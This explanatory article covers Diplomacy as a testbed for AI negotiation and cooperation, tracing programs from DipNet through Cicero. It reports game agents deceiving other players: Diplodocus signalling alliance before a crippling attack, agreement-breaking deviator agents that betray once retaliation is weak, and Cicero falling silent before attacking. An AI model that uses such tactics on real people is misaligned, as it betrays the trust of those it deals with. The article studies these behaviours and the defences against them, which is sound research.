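# Diplomacy as a test of negotiation, cooperation and deception in AI

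## How Diplomacy is played and why it tests cooperation

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe before the First World War. Each player commands the armies and fleets of one great power and tries to control most of the continent. Before every move, the players talk, often in private, and make whatever deals they like, but the rules don't hold anyone to a deal. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Computer scientists have written programs for the game since at least the late 1980s, because a good player has to win help from rivals, a skill of no use in chess. The best-known program, Meta's Cicero (2022), negotiates in English.

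### Where the game came from

Allan Calhamer (1931–2013), an American game designer, traced the idea for Diplomacy to a 1945 magazine article. As he recalled in *The Invention of Diplomacy* (1974), the article argued that several great powers of roughly equal strength would keep the peace because the others could unite against any aggressor. Calhamer and a school friend tried to turn this into a game but failed because they had only two players and no way to simulate a third party. He also drew on the card game Hearts, which worked best when everyone else combined against the leader. Calhamer thought that players who could negotiate might persuade each other to do this.

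At Harvard, Calhamer studied under the historian Sidney Fay, whose book on the origins of the war details the secret arrangements between governments. The Los Angeles Times' *Allan B. Calhamer dies at 81; inventor of Diplomacy game* (2013) quotes his reaction: "What a board game that would make!" Calhamer completed the game in 1954. Major companies rejected it, and in 1959 he paid for 500 sets. His *A Dozen Years of "Diplomacy"* (1966) describes assembling them in an apartment where the boxes left about six inches of clearance along three walls.

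### The rules

The board is a map of 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centres. Russia starts with four centres. Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey start with three each, which leaves twelve neutral. Each centre maintains one unit, either an army or a fleet. After every second turn the players count their centres and add or remove units to match, so once the neutral centres have been taken, a player can grow only by taking centres from other players.

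A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. Otherwise the survivors can agree to a draw, which they share equally under the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023). AI researchers often score draws differently. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) squares each player's number of centres and divides by the sum of everybody's squares. Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would score about 0.61, 0.24 and 0.15, so holding more centres raises a player's score even without a win.

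In face-to-face games, players negotiate for half an hour before the first turn and a quarter of an hour before each later one. They may go to another room, spread rumours or show each other documents. Each player then writes one order for each unit, which can hold, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, convoy an army across the water. The game has no dice, and the only luck is in the random draw of powers at the start.

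All units are equally strong, and a province can hold only one. A unit therefore needs support to push out another that stays put. Support is an order for a second unit to give up its own move and add its strength to the first. The second unit can belong to a different player, and most of the bargaining is about this kind of support.

### A promise about Burgundy

Players go by the names of their powers. Suppose Germany has an army in Munich and wants Burgundy, where a French army is holding. England has an army in Belgium, which borders Burgundy, and promises to support the German attack. Whether the attack succeeds depends largely on the order England writes down.

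| England's order to the army in Belgium | Attack | Defence | Result in Burgundy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support Munich to Burgundy | 2 | 1 | Germany moves in; the French army must retreat or disband |
| The same, but a second French army attacks Belgium from Picardy | 1 | 1 | The French attack cancels the support; nothing changes |
| Move to Holland | 1 | 1 | The German attack fails |
| Support the French army in Burgundy | 1 | 2 | The German attack fails |

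Judging an ally by results can mislead. In the second row, England kept its word and the attack still failed. Because everyone's orders become public, Germany can see that England kept its word, but not why England wrote those orders.

If Holland in the third row was a German supply centre that Germany had left empty, England's move was a stab, the players' term for an attack on an ally. Whether England also lied depends on what it intended when it made its promise. On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person while believing it false, and intends that person to believe it true. A promise concerns the future, but it usually also conveys what the speaker intends now, and Ayres and Klass (2004) point out in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach* that a speaker can lie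 about that. If England already intended to take Holland when it promised to help in Burgundy, it lied. If it meant to help, but changed its mind when France made a better offer five minutes before the deadline, it broke a commitment without having lied.

The two stories end in identical orders. In the reverse case, England promises support it doesn't plan to give, then changes its mind and gives it. England has lied without breaking a commitment. (The article by Ayres and Klass is about the legal version, fraud by someone who never breaks the contract.) Anyone with a record of a game can count broken commitments by comparing the messages with the orders, but counting lies requires evidence of what the speaker was planning when they sent the message.

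England can also mislead Germany without saying anything false. Suppose it promised help in good faith and then changed its mind. It might stop writing and let Germany go on expecting help. Or, if Germany writes to check, England might answer that France has been a nuisance all year and that it would love to see Burgundy fall. Both statements could be true, and Germany would probably take them for a yes. Philosophers call this kind of answer a palter. Neither the silence nor the palter is a lie on the traditional definition, though both can be deception.

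Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also count withholding information, or making true statements meant to deceive, as lying. The narrow definition, which excludes both, is more useful for Diplomacy because a player can follow a strict rule against false statements and still leave an ally badly misinformed.

### Allies who cannot all win

Players need each other's support but compete for supply centres. Two neighbours who trust each other can leave their shared border thinly guarded and send the spare units elsewhere, which gives both an advantage over a player who must guard every border. But two players cannot both hold the 18 of 34 centres needed to win, so "a player must eventually stand alone," as Renegade Game Studios put it.

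Taking the lead too early is dangerous because the other players tend to combine against a leader, much as Calhamer had seen in Hearts. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) collected more than 150,000 games between humans. Only 39.9 per cent ended with a single winner, and the rest were draws.

Paquette and colleagues describe the game as a sequential social dilemma, in which a person's own interest repeatedly conflicts with the group's. Each turn, a player must decide whether to help or betray a neighbour, knowing that the others will see the choice and may remember it when the player next needs help. This gives players some reason to keep promises that nobody can enforce. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, told Dharna, Lu and colleagues (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026) that lying works only if done sparingly, since each lie makes the victim less likely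 to trust the liar again.

Calhamer chose not to make alliances binding. He wrote that the freedom to lie came up "almost incidentally", as the most realistic and by far the most workable arrangement. A group in California tried binding alliances, but by Calhamer's account, its members spent the whole game litigating over violations and tricking each other into agreements they had not really intended.

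Players call communication "press". In full-press Diplomacy, they can say anything to anyone in private. In no-press Diplomacy, also known as gunboat, they cannot send messages, but they can still signal through their orders. For example, an unrequested order to support a neighbour's unit is a common way to propose an alliance.

Signals can mislead too. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues about playing Austria in a no-press game against Diplodocus, a Meta program playing Italy. Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre, normally an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units that had no tactical need for support, which Zijlstra read as "I want to work with you". When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left Austria a little exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. It is debatable whether such orders count as statements, and so could be lies,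 but they had the effect of a false assurance.

### Why the methods of chess fall short

In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy uses probabilities because players move simultaneously and a predictable player is easy to exploit. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how well a player will do from a given position. Neither can be a simple table, because a player close to victory may have 17 units with about 26 possible orders each, or roughly 10²⁴ combinations for a single turn. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate both.

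There are two basic ways to train a policy. In *imitation learning*, or behavioural cloning, the program learns to predict what humans did in recorded games. In *self-play*, it plays against copies of itself and shifts towards whatever brings better results.

Self-play has an impressive record in games for two players where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, such as chess, Go and heads-up (two-player) poker. A theorem that John von Neumann published in 1928 helps to explain why. Let u(p, q) be the first player's average result when the first player uses policy p and the second uses policy q. The second player's average result is then −u(p, q). If the game is finite, there is a number v such that

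max over p of min over q of u(p, q) = min over q of max over p of u(p, q) = v.

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee against the worst possible opponent, and the right side is the least an opponent can limit the first player to. In a balanced game v is zero, so each player has a policy that does not lose on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, that policy is to choose at random, playing each option a third of the time. It loses many single rounds, but no opponent can beat it in the long run. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that suitable self-play algorithms converge to such a policy given enough computing power. These algorithms need no knowledge of how humans play.

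Diplomacy is also zero-sum across all seven players, but the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not carry over. Germany and England can both gain in Burgundy while France loses, and no policy will save Austria if the other six players all attack. Self-play can still search for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player would do better by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's policy from any equilibrium is safe against every opponent. With seven players, it is good only as long as the others play their parts, and there may be many equilibria. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium and so is everyone driving on the right, but a driver who has learned one perfectly is dangerous in a country that uses the other.

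Language is the clearest example for Bakhtin and colleagues. Programs that learned to cooperate by talking only to copies of themselves would almost certainly not end up using English. Diplomacy without words also has conventions, such as what an unrequested support order means, and nothing would lead a program trained without any exposure to humans to adopt the human ones.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* supports this with an experiment. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program purely by self-play, and it became superhuman at a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. They used the same method for the seven-player game and had the resulting programs play alongside human-like ones, which had learned from human games. A single self-play program did poorly among six human-like ones, and a single human-like program did very badly among six self-play ones. The two kinds of program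 seem to have learned different equilibria.

The number of players only partly explains why self-play fails in some games. Self-play produced a superhuman program for six-player poker. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the 2022 paper on Cicero, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest that this may be because poker offers few chances to cooperate. Self-play can also fail with only two players if they share a goal. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), which used a simulated kitchen, starts from the finding that self-play programs cope badly with unfamiliar partners. The study instead trained a program alongside a varied population of other programs, with no human examples. Bakhtin and colleagues write that such methods have had some success in simplified settings, but that nobody had shown them to be competitive with humans in large collaborative games.

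Records of human games contain the missing conventions, but in chess, Go and Diplomacy, programs that only imitate people tend to play worse than the people they imitate.

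## How programs learned to play without conversation

To outplay the people it imitates, a program has to find better orders than theirs among a vast number of possibilities. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the seven players have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders each turn, whereas a chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves.

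Until 2019, the best programs relied on hand-written rules for rating provinces and coordinating units, and even the strongest, Albert, played far below human level. According to *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), in 2002 a group of programmers released DAIDE, a symbolic language that let such programs propose peace, alliances or particular orders without using English.

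### DipNet: learning from human games

Paquette and colleagues replaced the rules with a neural network, DipNet, which learned from the human games they had collected. Players could talk in about two thirds of these games, but the dataset left out their messages, so DipNet could learn only from their orders.

DipNet takes two inputs. The first gives the unit in each province, the unit's owner and the owner of any supply centre there. The second gives the previous turn's orders, coded to show who helped whom and against whom. These orders are the best evidence of alliances in a game without messages. The network then updates its description of each province using those of the neighbouring provinces. It does this 16 times, which is enough for information to cross the whole map.

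DipNet then chooses orders one unit at a time, ruling out illegal ones and taking account of those it has already chosen. It works across the map from top left to bottom right, so neighbouring units tend to get their orders soon after one another. This matters because a support order achieves nothing unless it matches what the supported unit does. On games held back from training, DipNet predicted 61.3 per cent of individual orders correctly when given the player's preceding orders. It predicted a player's entire set of orders correctly 23.5 per cent of the time.

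DipNet beat the older programs. A single DipNet won 28.9 per cent of its games against six copies of Albert, while a single Albert won 5.8 per cent against six DipNets. Seven equal players would each win at most 14.3 per cent.

Paquette and colleagues then trained DipNet further by self-play, rewarding it for gaining supply centres and for winning. The extra training changed how DipNet behaved but hardly affected its overall rating. The researchers counted how often support orders went to another player's unit, and how often this foreign support was effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it.

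| Players | Share of support given to other players | Share of that support that was effective |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| Humans, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

People supported each other about equally often with and without messages, but their support was three times as likely to make a difference when they could talk. Some of the ineffective support in silent games was probably meant as an offer of alliance. After self-play, DipNet gave other players more support, but that support was only about half as likely to make a difference. This is harder to explain as offers of alliance. Paquette and colleagues concluded that self-play had weakened the coordination DipNet had learned from people.

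### Best Response Policy Iteration

Anthony and colleagues, at DeepMind, looked for a form of self-play that would improve on imitation. A *best response* is the policy that does best against a given set of opponents' policies. Finding one exactly is out of the question in Diplomacy, so their method, Best Response Policy Iteration, approximates it by sampling:

1. Train a policy and a value function on human games.
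2. In each position, use the policy to sample several sets of orders that the opponents might give.
3. Sample a limited number of candidate actions for the player, each a full set of orders for that player's units.
4. Work out the position that each candidate would lead to against each sampled set of opponents' orders. Score the candidate by the average value of those positions, and play the one with the highest score.
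5. Play many games in which everyone chooses this way. Train a new policy to predict the chosen actions and a new value function to predict the results, then return to step 2.

If b₁, …, b_B are the sampled sets of opponents' orders, T gives the next position and V is the value function, the score of candidate c in position s is

Q(c) = (1/B) · [V(T(s, c, b₁)) + … + V(T(s, c, b_B))].

The method looks only one turn ahead, and relies on the value function for everything after that.

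Responding to the latest policy can make training go in circles, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Anthony and colleagues therefore tested two versions based on *fictitious play*, in which each player responds to the whole history of the opponents' policies. One version, FPPI-1, trains a single network to approximate the average of the best responses so far. The other, FPPI-2, samples the opponents' orders from a randomly chosen earlier stage of training. All the versions drew half their candidate actions from the original human-like policy.

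The table gives their average scores against DipNet. A win counts as 1, and the survivors of an unfinished game share the point equally.

| Version | One copy against six DipNets | One DipNet against six copies |
|---|---|---|
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 2.3% |
| Response to the latest policy only | 20.7% | 1.8% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 0.8% |

All three did better than DipNet. FPPI-2 was the strongest when the versions played each other, and a lone DipNet did worst against it. But FPPI-2 gained the least when it played alone against six DipNets, which was the closest the experiment came to a game with humans. A program could therefore become much stronger against similar programs without becoming equally strong against people.

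Anthony and colleagues valued Diplomacy as a test of cooperation because most real problems, from negotiating contracts to planning routes around congestion, mix shared and conflicting interests. They argued that six-player poker is a weaker test because players often fold until only two remain, and the rules forbid collusion. A good Diplomacy player has to deal with each neighbour in ways that benefit both sides, despite the temptation to exploit the neighbour's trust. The researchers also warned that their work could lead to manipulative programs, and proposed using the game to study how manipulation arises and how to detect it.

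### Strong play that people cannot use

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, showed that a program could reach human level without self-play training. Their program, SearchBot, starts from a policy that imitates above-average players on the website webDiplomacy. Each turn, it lists the actions to which this policy assigns the highest probability for each player, then uses *regret matching* to look for an approximate equilibrium among them. It simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times, and each simulated player shifts towards the actions that would have brought better results in earlier rounds. SearchBot assumes that everyone will follow the imitation policy on later turns.

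In 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6 per cent, against 14.3 per cent for an average player, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players. Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses by playing alone against six copies of the same program. The experts averaged 39.1 per cent against DipNet and 5.7 per cent against SearchBot.

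SearchBot's search stayed close to human play because both its candidate actions and its predictions about later turns came from human games. DORA, the program from *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, learned purely through self-play and used no human games. Bakhtin and colleagues started it with random networks, so it had to discover useful orders itself. This is difficult when a position may contain only two good actions, with a chance of about one in a million of finding either at random. DORA therefore started from promising actions and changed the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time, keeping changes that improved the result.

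In the two-player game, France against Austria, DORA averaged 87 per cent over 26 games against top human players, or 78 per cent after a statistical correction for luck, even though the humans could practise against it beforehand. In the seven-player game, one DORA among six SearchBots scored 11 per cent, below the 14.3 per cent that equal players would average, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent.

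Another test gives clearer evidence of differing conventions than these results, which alone might mean only that DORA was a somewhat weaker player with an advantage in numbers. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA by the same method from a different random start. Each version scored between 3 and 8 per cent when it played alone against six copies of the other. The two were equally well trained, so their poor scores are hard to explain by a difference in skill and more likely reflect different conventions. For example, two allies attacking a province have to agree on which unit moves and which supports. Either arrangement works, but the attack doesn't happen if both units support.

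The starting point of training also mattered. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program through self-play, starting with networks trained on human games and using human-like action proposals throughout. It scored 36.3 per cent against six SearchBots, but only 3.2 per cent against six DORAs.

### piKL: a price on unusual moves

A program that starts from human play can still drift away from it later. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with piKL, a planning method that penalizes departures from human play every time the program chooses a move. The method later became part of Cicero.

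Let τᵢ be player i's *anchor policy*, which imitates humans, and let πᵢ be the policy the planner is looking for. Instead of maximising the expected result uᵢ(π) alone, piKL maximises

uᵢ(π) − λ · KL(πᵢ‖τᵢ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of πᵢ(a) · log(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)) over all actions a, and equals zero only when the two policies are identical. The number λ sets how heavily this difference is penalized. With a high λ the player behaves much like a human, and with a λ near zero it chooses actions almost entirely by their expected results.

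If the other players' policies are fixed and action a has expected value Q(a), the best policy gives each action a weight of

τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a player has two options. People choose the usual one 90 per cent of the time, and it has a value of 0. They choose the rarer one 10 per cent of the time, but it has a value of 0.2.

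| λ | Weight of usual action | Weight of rarer action | Probability of rarer action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.12 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203 | nearly 100% |

The planner chooses the better action only slightly more often than humans do at λ = 1, but almost always at λ = 0.02. A moderate λ lets it correct common human mistakes while avoiding actions that people hardly ever take. At λ = 0.1, an action that people choose once in a million times would need an advantage of about 1.4 points, more than the full point for winning a game, for the planner to choose it as often as one that people nearly always choose.

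In a real turn, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, and their policies are not fixed. The algorithm therefore applies the same rule to every player, recalculates the values and repeats until the policies stabilize. The resulting policies also serve as a prediction of how the others will play.

Jacob and colleagues compared piKL with pure imitation and with search without a human anchor. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. At λ = 0.001, it played better and predicted human orders more accurately than the unanchored search. Staying fairly close to human play therefore improved the program's results, as one would expect in a game where a good plan often needs another player's cooperation.

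### Diplodocus against people

In their 2022 study of no-press play, Bakhtin and colleagues used piKL inside self-play to train Diplodocus. The anchor policy stayed fixed, so the program could learn from millions of new positions without its model of normal play drifting away from human play. The researchers also replaced the single λ with a range of values. When Diplodocus plans, it treats the others as a mixture of players, some close to the human anchor and others more calculating. It then chooses its own action with a very low λ, so it plays for the best result while predicting that the others will behave more like people.

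Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions, trained with different λ values, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six humans and one program. The humans knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The rankings cover the 43 participants, human or program, who played at least five games. They adjust for the strength of opponents and the power each participant played.

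| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

BRBot used the same kind of network but was trained to exploit opponents that all played exactly like an imitation policy. The margins of error, each one standard error, are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans or even than BRBot. The results do support Bakhtin and colleagues' more modest conclusion that Diplodocus played at least at the level of the experts in the tournament. Diplodocus also clearly beat BRBot in a separate set of games between programs, 28 or 29 per cent to 18.

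Three expert players reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest player and the one they would most like to work with, though they disagreed on which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". They agreed about DORA, which one expert said had "a habit of annoying many players and doing badly as a result". BRBot sent friendly support orders to everybody, which one expert pointed out amounted to signalling nothing.

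Zijlstra, whom Diplodocus had lured into an alliance and then attacked, told Dharna and colleagues that it "really pushed the skill ceiling" in no-press play. Staying close to human conventions had made Diplodocus a better partner but not a more trustworthy one. It had learned those conventions from games in which people betray each other, and it too could use a signal of friendship to set up a betrayal.

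### Agreements, and what happens when programs break them

DeepMind researchers studied trust more directly by letting programs make formal agreements. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with no-press programs trained using Anthony and colleagues' approach and added two simple forms of negotiation. In one, two players could agree not to attack each other's units or supply centres during the coming turn, or help anyone else do so. In the other, they could agree on the exact orders both would give.

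The programs chose agreements by simulating the next turn with and without each one, using the Nash bargaining solution as a guide. If a deal gives the two players expected results of x and y, and no deal gives them d and e, the solution is the deal that maximises (x − d)(y − e). A deal in which one side gains almost nothing gets a low score even if the other gains a lot.

At first, the programs had to keep their agreements. When they could agree on exact orders, programs that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical programs that could not. When they could make peace agreements instead, they won at most 56 per cent more often.

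Kramár and colleagues then let some programs break their word. A "Simple Deviator" made agreements but ignored them when choosing its orders. A "Conditional Deviator" assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and looked for the best response for itself, even if that broke the agreement. The Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as programs that always kept their agreements, because negotiation had made those programs predictable.

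Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some programs refused to make further agreements with anyone who had broken one, which reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes removed it. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, punished the offender for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent chose actions to maximise its own chance of winning minus the offender's, so it would give up three percentage points of its own chance to lower the offender's by four. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than the players they betrayed.

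But the Conditional Deviator was a crude opponent that broke agreements for even a slight gain and so drew punishment early. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a "Learned Deviator", which kept every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds so that it won as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents.

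| Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents | Peace agreements | Agreements on exact orders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Advantage in how often it won | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of deviation | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a deviation | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after deviating | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Because of punishment, the program did best by keeping almost all of its agreements. It broke the rest late in the game, when the victims could do little in response, much as human players sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal. The win rates of over 50 per cent don't show how much the betrayals helped, because the program broke agreements only in positions that already favoured it.

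Kramár and colleagues describe the communication in these games as almost entirely truthful, but they measured broken commitments, not lies. Until it first deviated, the Learned Deviator decided whether to honour an agreement only after making it, which is closer to a change of mind than to a false promise. The Simple Deviator came closer to lying because it never took its agreements into account, but nothing in its design amounts to a belief that its promises were false.

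Punishing a deviator also uses up effort that could go towards winning, so a Sanctioning Agent may do better by leaving the punishment to others, or by breaking agreements itself. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to an equilibrium but not fully stable. They suggested that playing repeatedly against the same opponents, or keeping track of reputations between games, might strengthen the incentive to cooperate. Unlike many agreements people make in English, each agreement between their programs specified exactly which orders it allowed, so a player could recognise any breach as soon as the orders became public.

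## How Cicero turned plans into messages, and what the messages achieved

The message "I've got your back in Burgundy" might promise support or no specific action, so a program that negotiates with people has to connect its messages to the orders it plans. Cicero, which Bakhtin and colleagues described in a 2022 paper, did this with a planner that chose the moves and a language model that wrote messages to fit them.

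### One turn, from board to message

During each negotiation period, Cicero repeats the following cycle:

1. A network trained on human games reads the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations. It predicts which orders each player is likely to give, and these predictions become the anchor policies for piKL.
2. Cicero runs piKL for itself and one other player at a time, because conversations are private. If Cicero and Italy are planning an attack on Turkey, the prediction for Turkey has to assume that Turkey knows nothing about it.
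3. Cicero combines the six predictions and chooses its own action.
4. It pairs this action with one for the player it is writing to. It considers only actions which that player seems likely to take and which a person might plausibly propose, then picks the one that would help Cicero most. The two actions form the *intent* of the message.
5. The language model writes several candidate messages to match the intent.
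6. Filters discard the bad candidates, and Cicero sends one of the rest.
7. Whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, it plans again. When time runs out, it plays the action it chose most recently.

In step 3, Cicero chooses the action a that maximises

u(a) + λ · log τ(a).

Here u(a) is the expected result against the predicted orders, τ(a) is the action's probability given the board and the conversation, and λ is 0.003. The second term weakly favours actions that fit the conversation. Cicero will choose an action that is a hundred times less likely than another if its expected result is about 0.014 higher, on a scale where an outright win is worth 1.

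The intent for the current turn was Cicero's real plan when it wrote a message. The intent also covered later turns, but a model that imitated humans chose those actions. According to the team's *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), this saved time, and careful planning mattered less when the future was so uncertain. A message about next year therefore reflected what a person might have said in Cicero's place rather than Cicero's own plan.

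Bakhtin and colleagues use an example to show how replies change Cicero's plan. Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England and asks, "Do you want to call this fight off?" The researchers then try three different replies from England.

| England's reply | Cicero's assessment | Cicero's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, if Cicero's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic | England will leave the English Channel (85% likely) | Withdraw the fleet and start moving armies off the coast |
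| No, Cicero might stab England | England will attack (about 90% likely) | Attack Edinburgh with the fleet and keep the armies on the coast |
| Yes, if Cicero's units also leave Kiel and Holland | Leaving both would make Cicero too vulnerable | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies on the coast |

The third reply would be dangerous for a program that only imitated people. In another example, the imitation model gives a 94 per cent probability that England will convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England never agreed to this, and the model switches to Belgium with 85 per cent probability. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat them as evidence of one. Cicero's planner also checks whether the move is a good one. It handles other players' lies in much the same way, by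 considering whether the sender would gain by doing something else, and has no separate test for whether an incoming message is deceptive.

### Attaching plans to human messages

The training data came from 125,261 games on webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included conversation, with 12.9 million messages in all. Bakhtin and colleagues started with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model already trained on internet text and trained it further on these messages. To make it write about a chosen plan, they first had to label each human message with the plan it expressed.

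Bakhtin and colleagues labelled messages with orders predicted by a separate intent model, rather than the orders that the two players went on to give, because the sender might have been lying or later messages might have changed the plan. They trained the intent model to predict orders from conversations, leaving out those that looked dishonest. To find these, they estimated how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores.

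To label a message, the intent model was given the conversation up to that point, plus a made-up ending in which both players said they had entered the orders. The label therefore showed what the players would probably do if they both acted on the message. On 194 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand, the predictions contained the right orders 97 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for a simpler baseline. The last four percentage points of the improvement came from leaving out the suspected lies.

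The language model then learned to write each message given its label. When a person promised support but attacked instead, the label showed the support if the labelling worked, so the model learned to connect the promise with an order to support. During play, the planner supplied Cicero's real plan in place of the label, so the messages largely matched what Cicero intended to do that turn.

Two expert players on the team rated messages for 126 situations, without knowing which version of the model had written them.

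| Information given to the language model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Intents helped most with fitting the plan, but even with them about one message in 14 contradicted it.

### Three kinds of filter

The first filter used 16 classifiers to detect nonsense. They were trained to tell real messages from corrupted ones, such as a message with "Paris" changed to "Picardy". In a test on 362 messages, the filter caught 83 per cent of the nonsense. In live games, it blocked 53 per cent of the messages the language model wrote.

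The second compared each message with the intent and blocked messages that would make Cicero's planned action seem less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 65 per cent of the 20 contradictions and also blocked 24 per cent of the other messages. The 65 per cent is a rough estimate because there were so few contradictions.

An accurate message can still harm Cicero, for instance by revealing to a neighbour which centre Cicero is about to attack. The third filter therefore estimated how each of eight candidate messages would change the recipient's orders, and how well Cicero's plan would then do. If the estimates differed enough, the filter dropped the worst three messages and chose at random among the rest. When experts had a preference, they favoured the accepted messages over the rejected ones 62 per cent of the time, modestly above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

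Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero stopped writing to a player once it had decided to attack them, because its honest messages all failed the filter for strategic value. But as published, that filter dropped only three of every eight candidate messages. The other filters, or the separate model that decided whether Cicero should write at all, probably contributed.

### The 2022 league

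Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league on webDiplomacy and sent 5,277 messages. Its mean score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. Nine people had higher averages, but six of them had played only once. Among the 19 participants with at least five games, Cicero came second, behind a player who averaged 35.1 per cent over 11 games.

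Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Cicero kept up partly by running each of its six conversations on a separate machine. The short turns left little time for detailed bargaining, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect the time pressure also made Cicero's mistakes less noticeable, since people in a hurry make similar ones.

The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that an AI was in their game until the study was over. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human. They also expected players who knew about it to treat it differently, since some people in an earlier no-press experiment had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. No in-game message suggested that anyone had noticed the AI, though one player mentioned a suspicion in chat afterwards.

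### Whether the talking won the games

Meta (2022) announced that Cicero was so effective at negotiating that people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants". *Science*, which published the paper, went further, saying in an editor's summary that AI had "mastered" Diplomacy. The league results don't settle whether Cicero negotiated that well, because a program can also score 25.8 per cent by choosing better moves. Diplodocus had scored about as much against people in games without messages.

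The *Supplementary Materials* contain some evidence that conversation improved Cicero's coordination with other players. For each turn in the league, the researchers worked out which orders Cicero would have given before any conversation. They then counted how often Cicero and another player coordinated their orders, with one supporting a move the other actually made. This happened 2.1 times a game with the pre-conversation orders and 2.6 times with Cicero's final orders. The human players, whom Cicero was beating, managed 3.5.

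Games between programs are harder to interpret. One Cicero scored 32 per cent against six programs that imitated people, but only 13.7 per cent when it sent no messages. A version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4 per cent, and it did just as well without intents or filters. The imitators had learned from human games that players who send many friendly messages tend to be allies, so they responded to the number of messages and hardly at all to their content. Among six other Ciceros, the version that sent more messages scored 15.7 per cent, barely above an equal share. A Cicero that neither sent messages nor took account of them scored 10.5 per cent.

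*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested the content of the messages more directly in 180 games among seven Ciceros, three of which could communicate. In a third of the games, these three wrote ordinary English. In another third, only their statements about moves got through, and in the rest, random messages from old human games replaced theirs.

In the best condition, statements about moves added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the middling power, added 2.8. Even a gain of 0.9 centres, the top of the interval, would be small compared with the advantage of playing France.

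### Games with people who knew

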